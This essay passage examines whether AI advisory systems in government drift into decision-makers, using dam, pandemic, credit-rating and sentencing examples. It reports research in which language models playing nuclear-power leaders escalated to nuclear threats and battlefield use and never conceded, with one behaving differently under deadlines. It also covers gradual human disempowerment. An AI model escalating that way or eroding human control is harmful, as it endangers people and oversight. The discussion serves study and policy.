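Elections also affect what politicians do before a catastrophe. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined county results from American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of natural disasters and federal spending on them. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

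At that rate, a governor who spends €2 million on new drains under the dam prevents €30 million of damage and gains no votes. If the governor does nothing and the town floods, paying €30 million in compensation may be popular. This incentive matters even when governors are not cynical, because politicians who attend to what voters notice are more likely to stay in office.

The result is an average from one country, and presidents differ from regional governors. Voters may also have a sensible reason to ignore preparedness, since they can rarely see whether the money was well spent, but politicians face the same incentives either way.

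Britain's spending fits the pattern. Public Health England, the agency that investigated outbreaks, had a budget of £287 million in 2019/20. The government later allocated £37 billion, almost 130 times as much, to an emergency test-and-trace programme. The two sums paid for different things, and no agency could have kept a testing programme of that size on standby. But Vallance told the inquiry that years of cuts to the agency's science budget must have reduced what it could do in the pandemic.

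Accountability to voters gives politicians a good reason to respond visibly once a disaster has begun, and little reason to prevent one. An advisory system could recommend flood drains every year, but that would not make them popular with voters. Publishing the rejected recommendation might help, because an opponent could hold it against the governor after a flood.

### What AI does in simulated nuclear crises

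The most detailed evidence on how language models handle catastrophic decisions comes from simulated nuclear crises. It is not reassuring about whether an AI would be a better choice than politicians, even if politicians are slow and unprepared.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

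The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each one a score but did not show the scores to the models. A score of 125 or more meant nuclear signalling, such as an alert or a demonstration. A score of 450 or more meant the use of battlefield nuclear weapons, which Payne labelled "tactical use". A score of 850 or more meant a threat of strategic strikes, and 1,000 meant strategic nuclear war.

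Accounts of the study differ on what happened in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to signalling in its title but quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes a blog post in which Payne says such weapons were deployed in almost all games.

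The paper reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games (20 of 21), and that at least one side reached a score of 450 or more in 95% of games. The second figure probably overstates the use of weapons, because a threat of strategic strikes scores 850 and so seems to count as tactical use even if no weapon goes off. The scores also include accidents, since the game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. The paper does not report in how many games a model deliberately fired a nuclear weapon.

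The rate is lower when counted by player instead of by game. About three-quarters of players reached 450, with Claude doing so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less extreme choices.

The games offered eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. After a nuclear move of any kind, including signalling, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

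GPT-5.2's behaviour also changed sharply when the game had a deadline. It reached 450 in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of those with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75% of those with a deadline. An adviser that behaved like this might give cautious recommendations in a test with no time limit and reckless ones in a real emergency. Payne concludes that developers should test models under different time pressures as well as in different scenarios.

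Some of this aggression came from the design of the games. The deadline games also used different scenarios from the open-ended ones, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. In one scenario, failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In another, whoever held more territory at the end won everything. The models were playing to win and had no voters, allies or children to consider. The results are much more relevant to wars than to floods, because a flood does not react to threats.

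Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have done better under the same rules. The paper cites research by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models, which were earlier ones, were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior. Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but Payne points out that we have few crises to learn from and that luck may have played a part.

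Developers have since replaced all three models Payne tested, and newer ones may behave differently. Payne has published the code, so researchers can run the same games with them.

The models in these games acted as leaders and never chose a concession. An advisory system would leave the choice to a person, but if it never suggested a concession either, a leader in a hurry might not think of one in time.

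### When there are only minutes

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, knew the satellite system was new, and had no confirmation from ground radar. Investigators later found that sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warnings.

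The Petrov case supports having an independent expert between the machine and the leader, though people often cite it as proof that humans must control nuclear weapons. Petrov was an unelected military officer with technical training. A second source of information and his knowledge of the system's weaknesses helped him assess the report of five incoming missiles. A political leader who received the same report would have had neither that knowledge nor the time to acquire it.

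The Petrov incident is also only one case, and we remember it because he was right. If the attack had been real, the same reasoning would have deprived the Soviet leadership of most of its warning time.

Models can discount a warning too, though not reliably. In Payne's first-strike scenario, the models received intelligence that the enemy might launch within hours. In one game, Claude wrote that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and began without escalating. In another, Gemini treated the warning as accurate and started a full nuclear war on the fourth turn.

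The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes a growing international consensus on the principle, but says countries have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it.

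A president who has six minutes to choose from a machine's list of responses is still formally a human in control. Kimball worries that AI will shorten the time for judgement and that the lists will leave out creative solutions. He proposes regular reports on how militaries use AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and a move away from plans that call for immediate retaliation. The last proposal may matter most for the president, because it is the only one that would allow more time to think.

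Conventional war already moves too fast for politicians to examine each decision. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled military system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one target every 86 seconds. Twenty officers sharing the approvals equally and working without a break would have had about 29 minutes per target. Planners may have studied many of the targets beforehand, so the speed alone does not prove that the checks were careless.

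One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on strikes and that he did not know what part Claude had played, if any. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so nobody outside the investigation can say how much the AI contributed.

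If the intelligence was out of date, an officer who read the same file would probably also have approved the strike. Elected leaders decided to go to war and could set the rules for choosing targets, but they could not have examined 1,000 targets in a day. In catastrophes this fast, politicians have to exercise most of their control beforehand.

### People who get only the hardest cases

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, discusses operators in places such as factories and cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, she observed, and leave the rest to a person, so the operator gets the hardest tasks but loses the everyday practice that would make them manageable. The operator also has to take over without a feel for what the process is doing. In manually controlled plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift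 to get that feel. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people, because people rarely have to step in.

Leaving only edge cases and catastrophes to politicians gives them too little practice. The governor in a split system might make five decisions about the dam in a year and then have six hours to decide whether to evacuate. An advisory system gives the governor 365 chances a year to practise, but a governor who signs the recommendations without reading them learns nothing.

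Recent research suggests that even experts can lose skills this way. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced the technology and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

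An older experiment helps identify which skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. A governor's work in a crisis depends almost entirely on mental skills like these.

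Doctors and pilots are an imperfect comparison for politicians, because they had spent years acquiring the skills they lost. Most governors have never managed a dam emergency, and any who learn how may lose the next election. The Government Office for Science told the inquiry that different people will be in charge when the next pandemic comes. Experience did seem to help while the same people stayed in office. Hallett found that all four governments planned their exit from lockdown better in 2021 than in 2020, and delayed lifting restrictions when a new variant appeared.

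Drills could give a governor some of that experience without a disaster. Twice a year, or eight times in a four-year term, engineers could run a simulated emergency with a real time limit. In half of the drills, the governor would have to decide without the system's recommendation. AI could also make the drills more varied. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that simulating large numbers of crises can expose weak assumptions before real events do, and that refusing to use AI for such analysis is itself a risk. It also argues that human judgement should remain central.

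But governments forget what they learn. A 2010 review of Britain's response to swine flu found that the government had not made good use of its behavioural scientists. Hallett found the same problem in the Covid response. During the mpox outbreak of 2022, modellers, doctors and behavioural scientists again worked too separately.

Plans agreed in advance depend less on the governor's memory. Before March 2020, none of the four governments had worked out how to impose or end a lockdown, so ministers had to design the policy while deciding whether to use it. If a plan for the hospital were already in place, the governor would only have to decide whether to start the evacuation, or could leave that decision to a rule like the one agreed in July.

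A plan can also make people overconfident. In early 2020, ministers relied partly on mistaken assurances that Britain was well prepared for a pandemic. A drill can show that the ambulances would take nine hours when the governor has six, and engineers can then fix the plan before a real storm. The region should rehearse the evacuation with the governor who would have to order it, and again soon after each new governor is elected.

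## Whether a system that starts as an adviser stays one

A region that rehearses with every new governor expects the advisory arrangement to outlast them all. But by the fifth governor, the system may be an adviser in name only. The legislature could change the law so that the gates move automatically unless someone objects. Or the law could stay the same, but refusing a recommendation could become so expensive or awkward that officials stop doing it.

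### When checking stops seeming worthwhile

Suppose checking one recommendation costs the region €500 in staff time, and an uncaught error costs €20,000 on average. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and checks catch every error, each check saves an average of €1,000 (0.05 × €20,000), twice its cost. Then the supplier cuts the error rate to 1%. Each check now saves only €200 on average, so the budget office stops paying for them.

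That decision is right if the €20,000 figure accounts for all the errors. But suppose one case in 10,000 also carries a hidden disaster that would cost €50 million. Catching these disasters would then be worth another €5,000 per case (€50 million ÷ 10,000).

| Error rate | Saved per case by a perfect check | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €1,000 | €500 |
| 2.5% | €500 | €500 |
| 1% | €200 | €500 |
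| 1%, plus a one-in-10,000 disaster | €5,200 | €500 |

With the disaster included, even the careless official who stops only 10% of bad recommendations would save €520 per case, slightly more than the €500 the check costs.

The region's own records, however, will probably make the checks look wasteful. In 1,000 cases, the chance of no disaster is about 90% (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). At 1,000 recommendations a year, about two governors in three would finish a four-year term without one. A governor who cancels the checks on taking office saves €2 million over the term and loses about €0.8 million to ordinary errors, an apparent saving of €1.2 million. The expected cost of disasters over the same term is €20 million, but most governors never see any of it. American voters have rewarded presidents for disaster relief but not for preparedness, so the region's voters are unlikely to complain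 about the missing checks.

Cancelling the checks also removes the evidence that could justify bringing them back. If new buildings upstream change how the river floods and the error rate climbs back to 5%, checking would again be worth twice its cost, but nobody would be measuring the error rate. Checking 20 random cases a year would cost €10,000 and, at a 5% error rate, have a 64% chance of finding at least one error. Random checks are almost useless against rare disasters, however. The region would need about 30 years of records without a disaster to show that the risk was lower than one in 10,000, so the argument for checking against disasters has to come from engineers who study how the dam could fail.

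### How advice gathers force

Other rules can make a recommendation close to compulsory without mentioning the governor. Suppose the region's insurer offers a €3 million discount if the dam follows the recommended release on at least 95% of days. The governor can still legally choose any release, but the region loses the discount if the governor departs from the recommendation on more than 18 days a year. Farmers' water contracts and the town's flood plan might also refer to the recommended release. Each of these rules is sensible, because the recommendation is a convenient public number, and nobody who wrote them meant to make it binding.

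Officials usually have to explain why they rejected advice, but not why they followed it. Kentucky's judges needed only a few words to override the state's advice on bail, and the advice still shifted many borderline decisions. A governor who had to write a report and defend it to the regional assembly would probably override the system less often, and would first stop contesting small differences. If the system recommends 80 cubic metres a second and the governor would prefer 75, the difference hardly seems worth half a day's paperwork. Over a year, though, an extra 5 cubic metres a second adds up to almost 160 million cubic metres of water.

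Human approval can also look like a handicap when rivals act without it. Suppose a neighbouring region lets its system open the gates of an upstream dam, and the water arrives 40 minutes later. A governor who needs 90 minutes to consider a recommendation can keep up only by approving it unread or by letting the downstream gates move automatically. Neither region may have wanted this. They could agree to give each other two hours' notice before a large release, but such agreements are harder to reach between military rivals or between companies competing for customers.

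Finally, the people who could decide without the system leave. If five engineers rarely find anything wrong, the region has a good argument for keeping only two, and it may keep the two who know the software. Those who remain get less practice, and even experts' skills fade without it. The governor can still reject a release of 80, but by then nobody can work out the right amount.

These pressures strengthen one another. Cancelled checks leave the engineers with less to do, so some lose their jobs. With fewer engineers, the governor finds it harder to write a convincing report against a recommendation. The governor then overrides the system less often, and insurers and suppliers can cite this as proof that the system is reliable.

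### Three advisers whose powers changed

Before 1997, British chancellors set interest rates and the Bank of England advised them. In 1993 the Bank began publishing a quarterly report with its own view of inflation, and from April 1994 the Treasury published the minutes of the monthly meetings between the chancellor and the Bank's governor, so people could see when a chancellor had rejected the Bank's advice. In May 1995 the chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, refused to raise rates when the governor, Eddie George, wanted him to. Inflation stayed within the government's target range of 1 to 4%, so the override seems to have done no great harm.

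Gordon Brown gave the Bank control of interest rates anyway, five days after the election of May 1997. The government still sets the inflation target. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury can take back control by order if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. No government used this power in the financial crisis of 2008 or during the pandemic.

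The Bank of England's advice became binding through an open political choice, and politicians still set its goal and keep an emergency power to overrule it. Publishing the advice probably helped bring this about, because each public disagreement gave investors a reason to ask whether the chancellor was putting votes ahead of controlling inflation. Publication makes an adviser more accountable, but it can also make the advice harder for politicians to reject.

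Credit ratings became powerful with much less debate. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative, and later rules for brokers, money market funds and banks relied on ratings too. Under Basel II, a set of international bank rules, ratings helped determine how much capital a bank needed. A €100 million loan to a company rated AA− required €1.6 million of capital (€100 million × 20% × 8%). If the agency lowered the rating by one step, to A+, the requirement rose to €4 million (€100 million × 50% × 8%). The agency's change of opinion meant that the bank had to find another €2.4 million, whether or not its own analysts agreed.

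When the American housing market collapsed, many of those opinions proved badly wrong. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. In 2010, Congress told federal agencies to replace the ratings in their rules with other measures of risk. The agencies removed many references, but investors still use ratings in private contracts, and European banks can still use them to calculate how much capital they need. Reliance on ratings had built up over more than 70 years, and it took a financial crisis to undo some of it, partly because every rule that used a rating needed a replacement.

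The American federal sentencing guidelines moved in the other direction, from binding to advisory. From 1987, judges had to use a grid that set a range of months in prison based on the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's criminal history. They could depart from the range only for limited reasons. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding system violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were establishing facts that raised the sentence. The Court remedied this by making the guidelines advisory.

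Before the ruling, judges sentenced roughly seven in ten defendants within the recommended range. By 2023 the figure was below half, according to the US Sentencing Commission. Judges do use discretion when they get it back, although prosecutors requested many of the lower sentences, for example to reward a defendant for helping with another case.

The guidelines also kept much of their force. Judges must still calculate the range first, and the Court held in *Gall v. United States* (2007) that a large departure needs a stronger justification than a small one. An appeals court may presume that a sentence inside the range is reasonable. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Court barred judges from applying a harsher guideline written after the crime, reasoning that even advisory guidelines create a significant risk of a longer sentence. A governor who always starts from the system's figure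 and has to explain only departures from it would be in much the same position as these judges.

All three examples are well known because something changed, so they can't show how often advisers gain power. If five out of 100 advisory bodies became binding, a search for dramatic changes would find only those five. Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs has advised ministers since the 1970s without gaining the power to decide, but its history also gives reason to doubt that ministers will take an adviser's evidence seriously. In 2009 the government put cannabis in a stricter legal category against the council's advice, and later that year it dismissed the council's chair, David Nutt.

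The examples also involve human advisers, whose output is limited. The Bank advised on one interest rate a month. A computer adviser can advise on every decision a government makes, so officials come under pressure to stop checking the advice much earlier.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has moved quickly from advice towards automation, but its ministers are not elected, so its example can't show how voters affect the process. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, it would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, where it would give technical advice and analyse decisions as members made them.

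In April 2026, the government announced a much bigger change, a plan to move half of its sectors and services to AI agents within two years. These agents are programs that can carry out a series of steps on their own. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and says the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt the technology. A minister who insists on checking each decision may therefore get a worse assessment.

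Officials argue for speed partly on the grounds that governments are competing with each other. At a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials in May, the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, argued that early adopters would lead international rankings and that slower governments risked a widening gap in capability. The four agents launched at the same event were more modest. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* says that one supports procurement teams, one improves data checks in tax audits, and one finds information for staff who deal with the public. The fourth manages IT services and helps technical teams, and it is the only one that sounds as if it might do much without a person, though its decisions are limited to computer systems.

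That same month the Cabinet put each minister in charge of a team responsible for converting at least half of the ministry's work to agents. It also planned to train 80,000 employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The training could help staff supervise the agents, but the conversion target gives nobody a reason to report that a task should stay with people.

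In August the project expanded from services to policymaking, under the slogan "human leads, AI enables". The news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) lists foresight, policies and government performance among the project's areas. On 2 September the Cabinet launched its AI adviser, a set of 32 specialised assistants that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal and recommend what to do. The adviser also links new topics to past Cabinet decisions (The National, 2026). This should help ministers to be consistent, but it could also make an old decision harder to abandon, because ministers will see it as the precedent in each new briefing.

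The adviser only makes recommendations, but at the same meeting the UAE Cabinet approved a separate system for issuing its decisions, "supported by agentic AI technologies". Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* gives the aim as continuity and speed, "within a governed framework". The system could be software that drafts and circulates decisions ministers have already made, or it could let routine decisions go through unless a minister objects. The announcement doesn't explain what happens if ministers do nothing, which would show which kind of system it is.

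Other parts of the government are following. Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, which runs the largest emirate, held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform two weeks later. AI tools "shaped discussion" of major public programmes there, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). In October the government revealed a "control tower" to track AI agents' decisions, according to Sky News Arabia's *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء" لمتابعة قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reports that in November it introduced a shared platform called FedAI. Middle East AI News describes FedAI as a system federal bodies can use to build and run their own agents.

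A control tower is a tool for supervising agents that already act, so it suits a binding system better than an advisory one. The UAE's AI is still officially an adviser at the top of government, but the government plans to automate the levels below. It has not explained which cases its agents must refer to people. Its announcements also give no figures on how often ministers reject the Cabinet adviser's recommendations, so it is too early to say whether those recommendations are already binding in practice.

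### Albania

Albania started with the stronger promise and then weakened it. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, named a virtual assistant called Diella as minister for public procurement. The law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) reports that Diella would assess every bid for a government contract and help make tenders "100% free of corruption". According to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*, the plan was for the system to eventually handle all procurement decisions.

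Legally, Diella was never a minister, because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be human. Daily Maverick (2025) calls the appointment a clever marketing ploy. The government didn't publish how the software would work, but AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* judged that it would probably at least partly decide which bids won.

By August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, and prosecutors were investigating the agency that built it. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior agency officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The agency's director and deputy director face charges, but nobody has been indicted, and the tenders in question do not include the development of Diella. Still, even an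 impartial algorithm gives little protection against corruption if dishonest people can choose its data or change its settings.

In November 2026 the government said that technology would support every stage of procurement while people made the decisions, which sounds like an advisory system. 24 Orë's *Rama* (2026) reports that in the same month Rama said he was aiming for procurement entirely through AI, and 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* (2026) reports that he repeated the aim at a forum in Paris. The statements are compatible only if "entirely through AI" means that software handles each step and a person still awards the contract.

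Even then, the person might have little left to decide. The Media and Information Agency, the government's press service, quotes Rama as saying that Diella will supervise the technical specifications, the calculation of maximum budgets and the evaluation of bids. Suppose a city needs water pumps and the system writes a specification that only one manufacturer can meet. An official can refuse to sign the contract, but the specification has already excluded every other manufacturer.

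So far there is little practice to examine. Rama said in November that the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. An undated announcement in the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives autumn of the following year as the economy minister's target for introducing AI. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, is due to join Diella in the new system.

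Rama's figures suggest that Albania had already reduced uncompetitive procurement without AI. Direct negotiations without competition fell from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. These are a politician's chosen statistics, and a tender can be competitive on paper and still be rigged, but they give Albania a baseline for judging Diella. If the share of contracts with a single bidder, which Rama puts at 23% for 2025, doesn't fall after the system is introduced, the case for giving it more power will be weak.

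Albania is a counterexample to the idea that power only moves towards the machine. Its government first promised that a machine would decide public tenders. After running into constitutional problems and a great deal of ridicule, it now promises that a human will decide. Neither promise has yet been tested in a real tender.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend worries about drift from one office to a whole society. They argue that people could lose control of their future through many small and reasonable decisions to use AI, without any system seizing power. The argument has four steps:

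1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, customers, soldiers and taxpayers.
2. As AI takes over that work, these institutions need people less.
3. People then lose much of the influence they had through being needed, and formal rights such as voting become harder to use effectively.
4. Losses in one area worsen the others, for example when companies that employ few people spend their profits on changing the law.

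At the dam, engineers, gate operators and police can each refuse an order, and Livermore wants to keep that friction. If software and machines do all these jobs, residents have only their votes, and the governor can legally reject a recommendation but has no staff who could suggest an alternative. On this view, a government could keep the system advisory in law for decades while losing the practical ability to reject its advice.

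The second step is more convincing than the third. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies treat them generously because they vote. People can evidently keep political power without being economically necessary. A defender of the argument would reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, many of whom have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has seen a democracy that needs almost no workers, so this part of the dispute relies on comparisons with countries funded by oil, where governments depend less on taxing their citizens.

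Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are more optimistic in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect people to keep control partly because poorly controlled systems make expensive mistakes, so companies will not want to use them. They also expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. The financial argument is persuasive for frequent mistakes, since a region where 5% of recommendations are wrong has good reason to pay for checks. It doesn't work for the one-in-10,000 disaster, because in most years a region that stops checking has lower costs than one that continues.

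Another objection is that AI which faithfully follows instructions will still leave somebody in charge. Livermore describes the resulting danger, a governor with too much power, which needs different remedies, such as courts and term limits. Kulveit and colleagues' argument can partly accommodate this, since most people would have lost influence either way. But a theory is hard to test if it fits both AI that follows instructions and AI that doesn't.

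Auditors can check Sienicki and Sienicki's three conditions, which are that people can still make the decision, replace the system and revise the arrangement. At a dam, they could ask when the governor last changed a release, whether another supplier could take over within a month, and whether the engineers could run the gates for a week without software. A region that fails all three tests has lost control of its dam, whatever happens to the rest of society, while a region that passes can still take back the work it has delegated, even if that is a lot of work.

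The histories of human advisers partly support both sides. Regulators relied more and more on credit ratings for decades, and nobody stopped them until after a disaster. But Congress then acted, and when the Supreme Court loosened the sentencing guidelines, American judges used their new freedom. In each case an outside institution forced the change, and there were still people who could do the work another way.

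### When a recommendation legally counts as a decision

European courts have already dealt with an adviser that claimed it made no decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions about people that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA could say that it had only supplied a number, and the lender could say that a human had made the decision. If both were right, the GDPR's restriction did not protect the applicant.

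The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The ruling is based on real rather than formal authority, a distinction that a nominally advisory system blurs. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the system actually applied to them.

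But the GDPR protects people only when a decision uses their personal data. The daily release at the dam uses rainfall and sensor readings, so the residents could not rely on SCHUFA to challenge it, even if it flooded their homes. They could rely on SCHUFA if the region used software to score flooded households to decide who gets aid first. The GDPR also allows automated decisions in some circumstances, including where a national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, so a government that wanted a binding system could pass such a law.

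The EU's AI Act is broader because it regulates particular uses of AI, whether or not they involve personal data. For uses it classes as high-risk, suppliers must design systems that people can understand, override and stop, and that help them stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most of the listed uses.

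Calling a system advisory may help its supplier avoid these duties. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, provided they do not materially influence the outcome. A supplier will naturally describe its product that way. The accuracy of that description depends on what officials do with the output, which can change after the supplier has filled in the forms.

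Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which amended the UK's version of the GDPR, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. This test is better than asking whether a human was present, since a governor's aide who signs 950 recommendations without reading them is present but not meaningfully involved. However, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a government under pressure to move faster could declare that a quick approval is enough.

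| Rule | What matters | Daily release | Scoring households for flood aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Whether the decider draws strongly on an automated result about a person | Not covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act | Whether the use is on the high-risk list and the system materially influences the outcome | Possibly covered, as a safety component in water supply | Probably covered |
| UK rules since 2025 | Whether a human is meaningfully involved in a significant decision about a person | Not covered | Covered |

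Rights like these also depend on people knowing that software affected them, and often they don't, according to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee, drawn from both Houses, calls British law on AI "patchy and confused". It wants a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also objects that large developers can pass legal responsibility to the organisations that use their systems. At the dam, that would leave the region liable for a flaw that only the supplier could have found.

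All these laws are better at catching a bad decision when someone it harmed complains than at preventing a system from gradually moving from advising to deciding. A court can rule that officials relied heavily on a score, but only after they have done so for long enough to leave evidence. The laws also help least with the decisions most likely to involve a catastrophe, because decisions about a dam or a power grid affect everyone but are not about any particular person.

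### Expiry dates, override records and retained staff

An arrangement with an expiry date ends unless politicians renew it. The regional assembly could authorise the advisory system for three years and make every rule that refers to its recommendations, including the insurance discount, expire on the same day. That would at least produce a list of those rules. After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators had to compile a similar list of rules that referred to credit ratings.

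But legislatures often renew laws without much thought. When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two until they lapsed in 2020. An assembly would probably renew a popular dam system with little scrutiny unless the law required an independent audit first.

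Published records of overrides would show changes that no single decision reveals. If governors departed from 12% of recommendations in the first year and 1% in the sixth, the assembly should find out why. The system may simply have improved, so the count would have to come with an audit of some approvals. Britain already requires central government departments to publish descriptions of many of their algorithmic tools, though Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in 2025 about slow progress. Figures on what officials do with a tool are more informative than a description of how they are supposed to use it.

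Publishing only the governor's overrides can speed the system's drift from adviser to decision-maker. The governor would have to defend every refusal in public but no approvals, much as the chancellor did once the Treasury published the Bank's advice. It would be fairer to select ten decisions at random each month and require the governor's office to explain each one, whether or not it followed the system's advice. The governor couldn't predict which approvals would have to be explained, so signing without reading would also carry some risk.

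The power to reject the system's advice or vote against renewing it does not help if the region can no longer run the dam without it. Officials need another way to run the dam the morning after a vote against renewal, or during a storm when the governor rejects a recommendation. Keeping three engineers who can do this, at €80,000 each, would cost €240,000 a year. If the system makes 1,000 recommendations a year and each carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a €50 million disaster, the expected loss is €5 million a year. The engineers would cover their salaries by preventing about 5% of that loss.

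The dam engineers' jobs will look wasteful in most years, so the region should protect them in law rather than leave them to the annual budget. It should also make the engineers run the dam without the system for two weeks each year, including at least one in the rainy season. During those weeks, the supplier's software could calculate its own releases in the background and stop the engineers if they were about to flood the town.
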